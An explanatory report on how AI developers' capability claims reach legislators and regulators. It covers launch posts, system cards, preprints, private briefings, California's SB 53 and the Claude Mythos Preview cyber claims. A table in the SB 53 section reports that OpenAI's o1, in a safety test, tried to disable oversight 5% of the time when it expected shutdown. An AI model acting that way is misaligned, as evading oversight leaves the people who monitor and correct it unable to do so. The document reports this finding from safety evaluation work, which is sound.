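# How AI Capability Announcements Travel from Lab Blog Posts into Policy

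## What is an AI capability claim, and what has been checked when it is published?

An AI capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given task, at a given level, under given conditions. Examples include a score on a mathematics exam and the statement that a model can find unknown flaws in a web browser. The company that built the system usually makes the claim first, in a capability announcement, which may be a publication or a private briefing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other developers release new models every few months, and each release brings dozens of new claims. Legislators and regulators cite these claims and sometimes act on them within days, while scientific checking tends to take months. It therefore matters what people outside the company had examined by the day a claim appeared, which varies with the kind of document.

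### The documents and who has checked them

Most people learn of a capability claim from a launch post, which a company publishes on its website the day it releases a model. The post is part technical report and part advertisement, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is typical. It reports that in prerelease testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. (To formalize a proof is to rewrite it so that a computer program can check every step.) Outsiders can check a formalized proof quickly once they have the file, but they cannot yet check some other claims. In its launch post for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had trained a model that beat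 one recently published in the journal *Science*, at a hundredth of the size. The company said it intended to publish the results "in the coming months". The same post included feedback from customers who had run their own tests. This is a limited form of outside testing, because the company decides who gets early access and which feedback to publish.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its own tests of abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages. In it, the company says it ran most of the evaluations (structured tests of what a model can or tends to do) in-house. Outside testers also contribute, but they may run few tests themselves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It worked mainly from information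 Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment before METR signed off on it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

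*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, a broader group of documents that includes system cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Some outside review comes after publication. Anthropic wrote a risk report in August 2026, and METR's reviewers assessed one section of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. They explained that they had worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it. As of December 2025, none of the 12 developers scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had committed to letting outsiders publish without suppression.

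In a threat report, a company describes misuse it has found on its own service, such as hackers using a model to break into networks. The implied capability claim is that the model can do at least what it helped the attackers do. The evidence is in account logs and conversations, which the company has good privacy and security reasons not to release. On publication day, outside readers usually have little beyond the company's description of those logs.

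A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free online server where volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and filed under the right subject. If it looks acceptable, "the moderator does nothing and the submission gets posted", according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. A moderator for its language-processing section wrote in *moderating principles* (2022), "There is essentially no quality control." The computer science section has since begun to require proof of peer review for survey articles and position papers, after receiving a large number of them, many AI-generated. The change does not apply to ordinary research papers, according to the news site The Decoder, and those are the papers likely to carry a capability claim.

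The last type is the private briefing, in which a developer's staff tell officials about a model before publishing, or instead of publishing. Outsiders cannot check any of the claims, and may not know that the meeting took place. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting on tests. Anyone filling it in would have to list which audiences received the results at each stage, which would at least put the briefing on record.

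### Five pieces of a claim

A capability claim in any document has five parts: the exact model version, the test setup, the score, the comparison, and the inference from the test to the real world. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other four are sound.

The product name may not show which version of a model was tested. Developers save "snapshots" of a model during training and keep variants, including "helpful-only" ones without safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a score for Mythos may reflect abilities that an ordinary Fable user cannot use. On 9 November 2026, the day Mythos 5.2 came out, METR published its view that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

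The test setup is everything the model is given to work with, including tools, instructions, computing budget and number of attempts. "Formalized in 30 hours" gives a duration but not the number of attempts or the amount of human help. Even developers can lose track of the setup. In a list of corrections to the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic admitted that its published scores for one benchmark came from runs made before a grading change it had described was in place.

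Readers need the margin of error to interpret a score. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a "50 percent time horizon" of at least 16 hours, which means, roughly, that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so repeating only the 16-hour figure leaves out how uncertain the estimate is.

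A claim that a model is better also depends on what it is compared with, which may be an older model, a rival or a human expert. Anthropic states in its 5.1 system card that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own published results or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself. Two companies seldom use identical test setups, so a lead of a few points may come mostly from the setup rather than the models.

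Informed people can accept every number in a capability claim and still disagree about what to infer from them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed Anthropic's tests of whether Mythos 5.2 could help develop biological weapons. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants told Anthropic that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, but graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its second biological threshold, the point at which a model could substitute for rare expert talent. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold. On a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, he thought Anthropic had reached the wrong conclusion.

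### How a sound score can carry an unsound inference

In September 2025, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a short guide to this last problem, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The guide advises policymakers to ask what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. It briefly gives the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as one example.

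*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the brief, gives the example of an imaginary system that answers 15 of 20 olympiad problems correctly. Nobody disputes the 75% score, but someone might use it to claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The first claim requires a small inference, from one sort of mathematics problem to another. The paper justifies it by pointing to undergraduate techniques in olympiad problems, which is a bit generous, since the organizers set problems that can be solved with school mathematics. The second claim requires a much larger inference, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, which the contest barely tests.

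The brief distinguishes a "criterion" from a "construct". A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, like accuracy on a given textbook's questions. A construct, like "mathematical reasoning", is abstract and can only be measured indirectly. The wider the gap between what the tester measured and what the company claims, the stronger the evidence has to be. To find the gap, the brief has readers ask whether the test covers all the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an established standard, whether it measures the intended ability rather than a related one such as test-taking skill, whether the result holds in other settings, and what happens when people use the score.

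The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. According to the brief, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialized science in general, and hardly any to a claim about general reasoning. The brief describes these ratings as subjective, and another reader might grade one or two differently. Still, the brief seems right not to reject a test because it fails to prove the broadest claim based on it.

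An unsupported claim can still be true. The olympiad example holds even though models are plainly good at mathematics by late 2026. Solving open problems in physics and formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem are much better evidence of expert-level reasoning than a contest score, because they are closer to what experts do.

### Peer review, reproduction and replication

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to independent experts, who question its methods and ask for changes before it is published. They can catch a missing comparison, a vague description, or a conclusion that the data don't support. They rarely rerun the tests, so they can miss a bug in the scoring code or an invented result.

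Developers seldom submit a flagship model for formal peer review. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the reviewed paper appeared in *Nature* that September. This made R1 the first major language model to be formally peer reviewed, CGTN's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* (2025) reported. The published version disclosed new facts, including a training cost of about $294,000, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*. After the paper came out, a researcher in AI governance published a critical review of its methods and claims, and explained the reasons in *Behind the Paper*.

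Those eight months are also a large part of why the field relies on preprints. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, so a review as long as R1's would have ended long after Fable 5.1 was out of date. Preprints are also free to post and read, and they establish who had a result first. Data & Society, a research institute, describes arXiv's mission as rapid, open dissemination, and arXiv does this well. But readers outside the field can mistake a paper's presence there for approval.

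*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report Congress requested from the US National Academies, defines reproduction as running the same analysis on the same data with the same code and getting the same result. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the nearest equivalent is often to score the developer's saved answers again. Rescoring would expose an arithmetic error or a misdescribed grading rule, but not a flaw in the test itself. If the questions had leaked into the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, rescoring would produce the same inflated number.

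Replication means asking the same question again with new data. For capability claims, the valuable kind is independent replication, a repeat of the test by people who neither built the model nor depend on its developer for the result. With new questions, it can reveal contamination or a score that appears only under one company's special setup. METR did a little independent testing of Mythos 5.1, but its work was mostly an expert reading of the developer's figures. Outsiders often cannot fully replicate a result. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the strongest results in the Mythos 5 system card depend on private test frameworks, very large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, and it found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

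A failed replication is hard to interpret because the outsiders may have used poorer tools or a different version of the model, and the committee warns that finding out which takes time and money. The National Academies counts two results as replicating if they are consistent given the uncertainty, even if they are not identical. A second laboratory that put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 10 hours, or at 40, would therefore not have contradicted METR. Replication also cannot fix a weak inference from a result, so ten laboratories could get the same olympiad score without coming any closer to showing human-expert reasoning.

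### What a claim can lead to

Policy responses to a claim run from words that bind nobody to laws that bind everyone. From weakest to strongest:

1. A mention in a speech. It has no legal effect, but it puts the claim on the public record, where others can cite it.
2. A letter, in which legislators or officials put questions to a company or press an agency to act. The recipient can often decline to answer.
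3. A hearing. Witnesses answer in public, sometimes under oath, and the transcript becomes a source for later documents.
4. Agency guidance, in which a regulator explains how it reads existing law or what practice it expects. Guidance is not normally binding, though companies under that regulator's supervision have reason to follow it.
5. An executive order. The head of government instructs the agencies, and private companies mostly feel it through what the agencies then do.
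6. A binding restriction, which a named company or a class of companies must obey. In 2026 a US export-control directive closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for every user.
7. A statute, which stays in force until a legislature or a court undoes it. It can also give legal weight to claims that nobody has made yet: Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk and so carry heavier duties.

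The order follows legal force, which does not determine speed. A statute usually takes months or years to pass. The export-control directive, an emergency measure, had more legal force than any hearing and was issued much faster than a statute.

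## How do capability claims reach legislators and regulators?

Developers publish far more capability claims than officials can consider. Those that reach officials mostly do so by one of five routes: private briefings, testimony at hearings, press coverage, written comments to agencies, and expert reports that governments commission. In a private briefing, the developer chooses the evidence and few others see it. Agencies usually post written comments on a public website, where anyone can read them and object.

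### Why most claims get no attention

Political scientists use the word "agenda" for the subjects that officials are seriously considering at a given time. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the best-known account of how a subject gets there. Kingdon described three streams of activity, summarized in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposed solutions. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the public mood to be. When the three come together, a "window of opportunity" opens and change becomes possible. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that many windows open and most close before anyone can use them, because attention jumps to another problem. People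 who want a particular solution therefore do well to have it ready beforehand.

Within the problem stream, Kingdon distinguished indicators, feedback and focusing events. An indicator is a statistic that shows a problem changing, and feedback is what officials learn from evaluating existing programs. Most capability claims work as indicators. Benchmark scores and METR's time horizons rise with each release, and specialists follow them closely. But Kingdon thought that problems usually need "a little push" before people in government notice them. The push may be a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience.

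The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2018) argued that Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad. Birkland's 1997 book defined a potential focusing event more narrowly, as a sudden, relatively rare event that harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm could come. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract, and many disasters change nothing.

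An ordinary model launch meets few of these conditions. Launches come every few months, the posts are mainly about benefits, and no particular community has reason to feel threatened. A claim that a model can break into the software banks rely on does much better, because it identifies a harm and a group that would suffer it. Such a claim, about Claude Mythos Preview, led to the April 2026 meeting between US officials and banks. It also helps if an agency is already responsible for dealing with the harm. DeLeo and colleagues include a field's existing institutions among the factors that determine how much attention an event gets, along with its suddenness, severity and framing. Bank supervisors can act on a hacking claim the day they hear it, whereas no agency is responsible for responding to a claim that a model has solved an open problem in mathematics, even though that claim may matter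 more in the long run.

The theory does not fit capability claims perfectly. Researchers developed it mostly on oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes, where the damage is visible. A capability claim reveals a possible harm only if the claim is true, so the attention it draws depends on how far officials believe the developer. Pandemics may be a closer comparison. DeLeo and colleagues studied how COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks affected the number of stories in the *New York Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*. COVID-19 had a profound effect on both, although experts had expected a pandemic and it did not strike suddenly in one place. They add that indicators that accumulate fast enough, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can put an issue on the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. They also cite research finding that policy windows tend to open through accumulated experience and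 seldom through a single event. A series of worrying system cards from several companies might have the same effect even if no single card did.

Attention does not guarantee action, either. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings regularly dominate the agenda but rarely change the law. What the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a policy monopoly may partly explain this. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes it as a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. While a monopoly lasts, policy can stay the same for a long time. AI companies do not have a full monopoly, since legislators hear from plenty of critics. But the companies produce much of the evidence about their own models,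 which gives them unusual influence over how the problem is defined.

### Private briefings

Private briefings are the hardest route to study because they leave few written records. Some happen as a matter of deliberate policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit agreed to publish safety information and give more detail to trusted parties, including their home governments. The EU AI Act likewise requires developers to disclose some information to the EU and national authorities. There are good reasons to disclose privately, since a full public account of how a model broke into a piece of software would also help attackers, and early notice lets a government warn the people at risk.

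A briefing does not meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event together. Journalists, engineers and opposition politicians can all inspect the damage after an earthquake, but outsiders may see neither the evidence a developer gives officials in a briefing nor its account of what that evidence means. The way people first describe a problem narrows the solutions they go on to consider, so framing matters a lot at this stage. Officials with technical staff can ask for the test setup and the number of attempts, while other officials have to decide mainly on how much they trust the company.

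Researchers cannot easily count these meetings. Lobbying disclosures may record how much a company spent and, in some places, whom it met, but they seldom record what it told officials about a model. Any comparison of the routes therefore relies on the public ones and may miss the most influential conversations.

### Testimony at hearings

Hearings do leave a record, and Leach (2026) analyzed six of them in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held the hearings, titled "Oversight of AI", in 2023 and 2024, and heard 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, coded the transcripts for recurring themes, and looked at how senators took those themes up.

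Most of the witnesses had some connection to the technology industry, but current company representatives were a minority, so the paper overstates in describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the industry. Its appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them as representing only technology companies, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and senior executives of Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM. Five more combined another role with a present or past tie to the industry, such as Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach lists under both academia and industry. That brings the total with an industry connection to 13 of 21, whereas the paper's text gives "ten of sixteen participants".

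The witness list also varied widely by topic. No technology company testified at the hearing on the future of journalism, where three of the four witnesses represented media businesses. Former staff of OpenAI and Google testified at the last hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives". Former employees can tell legislators what a company has chosen not to publish, so testimony is one of the few ways such information enters the public record.

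Leach found that senators often repeated the industry's claims without the qualifications. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company was working on tools that might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", which made them sound like present abilities.

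The example is a good one, but it is hard to know how typical it is, because Leach gives representative quotations without counting how often senators dropped or kept a qualification. Blumenthal was speaking at a different hearing and may have picked the idea up elsewhere. In another of Leach's examples, Senator Dick Durbin kept the qualification, speaking of AI's "positive potential". Leach also believes that language models only copy their training material and will never live up to the industry's promises. That view has become hard to defend now that models solve open research problems, but the observation about lost qualifications does not depend on it.

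Few of the statements Leach quotes are capability claims in the strict sense, which would specify a task, a level of performance and the conditions. Most are forecasts. Leach groups them into three themes: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America needs to stay ahead. The boldest number came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and, according to Leach, did not explain the evidence for it at the hearing. Durbin's other example, software that turns a website sketched on a napkin into working code, is much closer to a testable claim. A legislator who wants facts about current models would probably learn more by asking for examples like that one than by asking what the technology will do for medicine.

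### Press coverage

Newspapers reach officials and voters on the same morning, which is close to what Birkland's definition requires. A minister can take a week to think about a hacking claim heard in a briefing, but may have to answer questions the same day if it is on a front page. The press can also bring a claim to people who would never open a system card.

There is little direct evidence on this route, given its importance. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analyzes opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s to 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Its preliminary results support the hypothesis that politicians were fairly quiet and that an elite outside party politics led the debate, with academics the most influential. If the pattern holds elsewhere, legislators may encounter many capability claims only after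 academics have interpreted them. But opinion articles are a small part of a newspaper, and the study does not cover how reporters handle a launch post on the day it comes out.

Company research can also get into the news before it has been formally reviewed. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) cites work finding that industry preprints attract substantial media coverage and many citations before that review. It suggests that companies use preprints partly to shape public narratives and establish themselves as leaders. Researchers could use DeLeo and colleagues' method to count news stories and mentions in Congress after each major launch, and see which kinds of claim get from the news to Congress.

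### Written comments to agencies

The best numbers on what evidence reaches government come from written comments to US federal agencies. Before deciding on a proposed rule, an agency generally has to publish it, invite comments and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. The file for each proposal or request is called a docket, and most dockets are public.

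Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 40 AI dockets from 10 federal agencies, choosing only those that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed unreadable files, duplicates from mass campaigns, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. This left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and matched the research articles against bibliographic databases. On a test set, roughly one in five of the citations the model returned was wrong.

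Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in the comments, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints, which had not been through peer review. Articles that were preprints on the day of the comment counted as preprints even if a journal later accepted them. The raw share ranged from 26.4% among trade associations to 51.0% among civil society groups, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant after adjusting for comment length and repeated comments by the same organization. Citing preprints seems to be common practice across the field.

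Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Other research has put the figure for computer science as high as 66%. Tran and colleagues think the gap probably exists because recent preprints have had less time to be published. The remaining preprints are not necessarily wrong, and some may never have been submitted for peer review. But an agency reading the comments when they arrived had no way to know which preprints would later pass peer review.

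In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations supplied 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Businesses relied mainly on websites, citing about one research article for every six web pages, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues began with the worry that industry might overwhelm regulators with technical material, which scholars call information capture, but they found little support for the idea that public comments alone do this.

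That is somewhat reassuring, but companies may just be putting their effort elsewhere. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, testimony and the media. A company that can brief an agency's director has less need to support its public comments with citations.

When businesses did cite their own research, they mostly cited preprints, which have not been peer reviewed. Of their 117 citations to their own papers, 75 (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 178 of 462 (38.5%) for universities. Universities cited themselves far more often overall. Their own papers made up 40.3% of the research works they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. The comparison of preprint shares is exploratory and the business figure rests on a small number of citations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone. It fits how AI companies publish, since they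 have little reason to wait for a journal. An agency that wants their latest results will usually have to rely on unreviewed work.

Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of self-citations of all kinds. These 38 were thirteen civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An official judging whether a comment draws on a wide range of evidence would therefore learn more from knowing which organization wrote it than from knowing the organization's type.

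The 41.9% figure covers only research articles, so it leaves out most of the documents in which capability claims first appear. Launch posts and system cards on company sites would mostly count as websites, the largest category of evidence, and the researchers did not examine what those websites contained. The share of unreviewed material in the comments must be a good deal higher than the preprint figure suggests.

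The study also does not measure what effect any of this had on rules, and many of the dockets have not produced a regulation to compare with the comments. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have more influence than most other commenters. They also cite Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies mention comments to build a record they can defend in court. A capability claim could therefore appear in an agency's published reasoning without having influenced its decision.

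### Preprints in AI policy research

Tran and colleagues remark that their preprint figure is nearly identical to one from Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne (2025), who reported that preprint citation rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The documents in that study were academic papers, as an earlier version of the work by Suh and colleagues makes clear, although Tran and colleagues call them "AI policy documents". The researchers searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly journals, for papers from the United States, Europe and South Korea with the keywords "AI" and "policy". They state that they did not examine official policy documents or government publications.

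The two percentages also measure different things. Suh and colleagues counted the share of papers that cite at least one arXiv preprint, so a paper with one preprint among 60 references counts the same as one with 60 preprints. Tran and colleagues counted the share of individual research citations that went to preprints. Both figures are near 40%, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either one.

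For the three regions in the earlier version combined, the share of papers citing an arXiv preprint rose from 3.7% (9 of 241) in 2015 to 38.5% (1,338 of 3,478) in 2024. The American share, however, fell from 50.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024. Suh and colleagues link the overall growth to the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but they ran no statistical tests, and yearly totals cannot separate the effects of those events from those of other developments in AI at the time.

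Some of the increase is part of a wider change in science. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) examined citations by long-established journals in all fields to preprints on six large servers. The share of journal articles citing at least one preprint peaked at nearly one in five in 2021. A growing share of the citations went to preprints that no journal later published, and the growing supply of preprints did not explain this trend. AI policy papers seem to cite preprints about twice as often as journal articles in general, though the two studies drew their samples differently.

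None of this shows how much unreviewed research governments cite in their documents. Suh and colleagues mention that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework both cite preprints, and that EU legal texts rely more on peer-reviewed work, but they give no counts. The academic papers still matter because officials and their advisers read them, and a preprint may look more established when it appears in a journal's reference list. Readers aligned with different US parties may also see different research, since congressional committees and think tanks aligned with each party cite largely separate sets of papers.

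### From company system cards to a California law

Governments can ask experts to sort through the evidence. California did this in September 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Newsom objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. He asked three scholars to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

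The working group relied on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review by 96 experts, for its general picture of AI. But a review of that size soon goes out of date. Bommasani and colleagues largely used the companies' own documents to describe what had changed since the veto. They cited an OpenAI system card again later in the report, in a discussion of simulations and testing.

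| Company document | What the California report cites it for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 system card | In a test where o1 was led to expect a shutdown and monitoring, it tried to disable the oversight 5% of the time |
| OpenAI, risk ratings of late February 2025 | "Medium" risk for cybersecurity, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 system card, February 2025 | A "substantial probability" that the next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons |
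| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini system card, April 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | The model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and a version from the next few months might reach the critical level |
| Anthropic, system card of May 2025 | Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which could help users find dual-use biological knowledge and source nuclear-grade uranium |

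Bommasani and colleagues openly described most of these statements as "Frontier AI companies' own reporting", and wrote that the examples of models resisting oversight probably did not show any immediate risk. They also called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". They were less careful about what the statements had in common. "Medium" is a point on OpenAI's scale, ASL-3 is Anthropic's category, and the critical level is Google's. Each statement is a company's judgment against a standard it wrote itself, so together they don't measure a single trend, though they can appear to when listed side by side. Several are also forecasts about models that did not yet exist. Anthropic said in February that its next model might need stronger safeguards and applied them in May, so that forecast came at least partly true, but Anthropic made both judgments.

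The newest claims had the least time for review. The report names 24 outside experts who reviewed the draft of 18 March, including Bengio and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. That draft cannot have included the April and May system cards, which are part of the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues say had emerged since the draft. The working group took further feedback before it finished, so others may well have seen the additions. Still, a claim from the May system card reached a report for the governor within weeks, and haste may explain an error in the sentence about Claude Opus 4. The report says that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which has one negative too many and, read literally, reverses the company's reason for adding them.

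The report did not endorse any bill, but State Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. At that point, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only stated an intent to set safeguards for frontier models, the most capable kind, and said that these might include the working group's findings. This is much what Kingdon's account would predict, since Wiener had a bill in place before the window opened and had left room in it for the expert advice the governor had asked for. After the final report came out, a California State Assembly analysis stated that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, names the working group in its opening findings. The law firm ZwillGen also concluded that the law draws extensively on the report.

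Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Much of it corresponds to a principle in the report:

- The report called for more transparency about safety practices and testing. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
- The report recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. The law sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists regular reporting to state regulators among the main duties of large developers.
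- The report asked for clear protection for whistleblowers, and the law extends it.
- The report accepted computing power as an imperfect but workable way to decide which companies a policy covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The specific capability claims did not make it into the law. None of these duties depends on whether o3 was really close to helping a novice make a biological weapon. In Kingdon's terms, the system cards contributed to the problem stream, as reasons to act soon, while the solutions came largely from elsewhere, including the report's case studies of tobacco, energy and the early internet. This made the law fairly robust, because a duty to publish safety information would still have made sense, and arguably more sense, if one of the companies' statements had turned out to be wrong.

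The report's effect on the outcome is less clear. SB 1047 had also sought transparency about safety practices, and the same senator wrote both bills, so some of these provisions might have passed without the working group. The report's clearest contribution was probably political, giving a governor who had vetoed the first bill an expert basis for signing a narrower one.

The recommendation for third-party evaluation fared worse than the others. The report, whose motto was "trust but verify", treated it and whistleblower protection as key ways to check what companies say. But the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of SB 53's main requirements does not include outside evaluation. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. That evidence will come mostly from the developers,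 in documents much like the system cards that the working group had cited, although the law prohibits some false statements.

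## What did governments know when they acted on Claude Mythos Preview?

California's working group took nine months to finish its report. In April 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs on the same day Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Eight weeks later, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and hacking. Anthropic made claims about the model's skill at both vulnerability discovery, which is finding a weakness in software that an attacker could use, and exploit development, which is building the code or input that takes advantage of the weakness, for example to seize control of a machine. An attack needs both, but the evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models is much stronger for exploit development.

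### Before the announcement

Officials heard about the model before Anthropic published anything about it. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The warnings may have started earlier, since Fortune (2026), citing Axios, dated them to at least a month before 10 April. Outsiders had only a leaked draft of a blog post, which called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The lines Axios quoted from the draft included no test results.

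About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, names Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies as participants. Several rival developers were on the call, so Vance and Bessent were probably worried about a whole class of models, not just one product.

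An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had told senior officials about the model's full capabilities, for attack and defence, before any outside release (quoted in heise online, *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*). Another Anthropic official told Axios that the company had been briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

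At this stage the evidence consisted of Anthropic's internal tests and the experience of some partner companies that had used the model for several weeks. The public record doesn't show which figures or logs officials saw, or whether anyone asked how many attempts it had taken to get a result.

### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It would instead give the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

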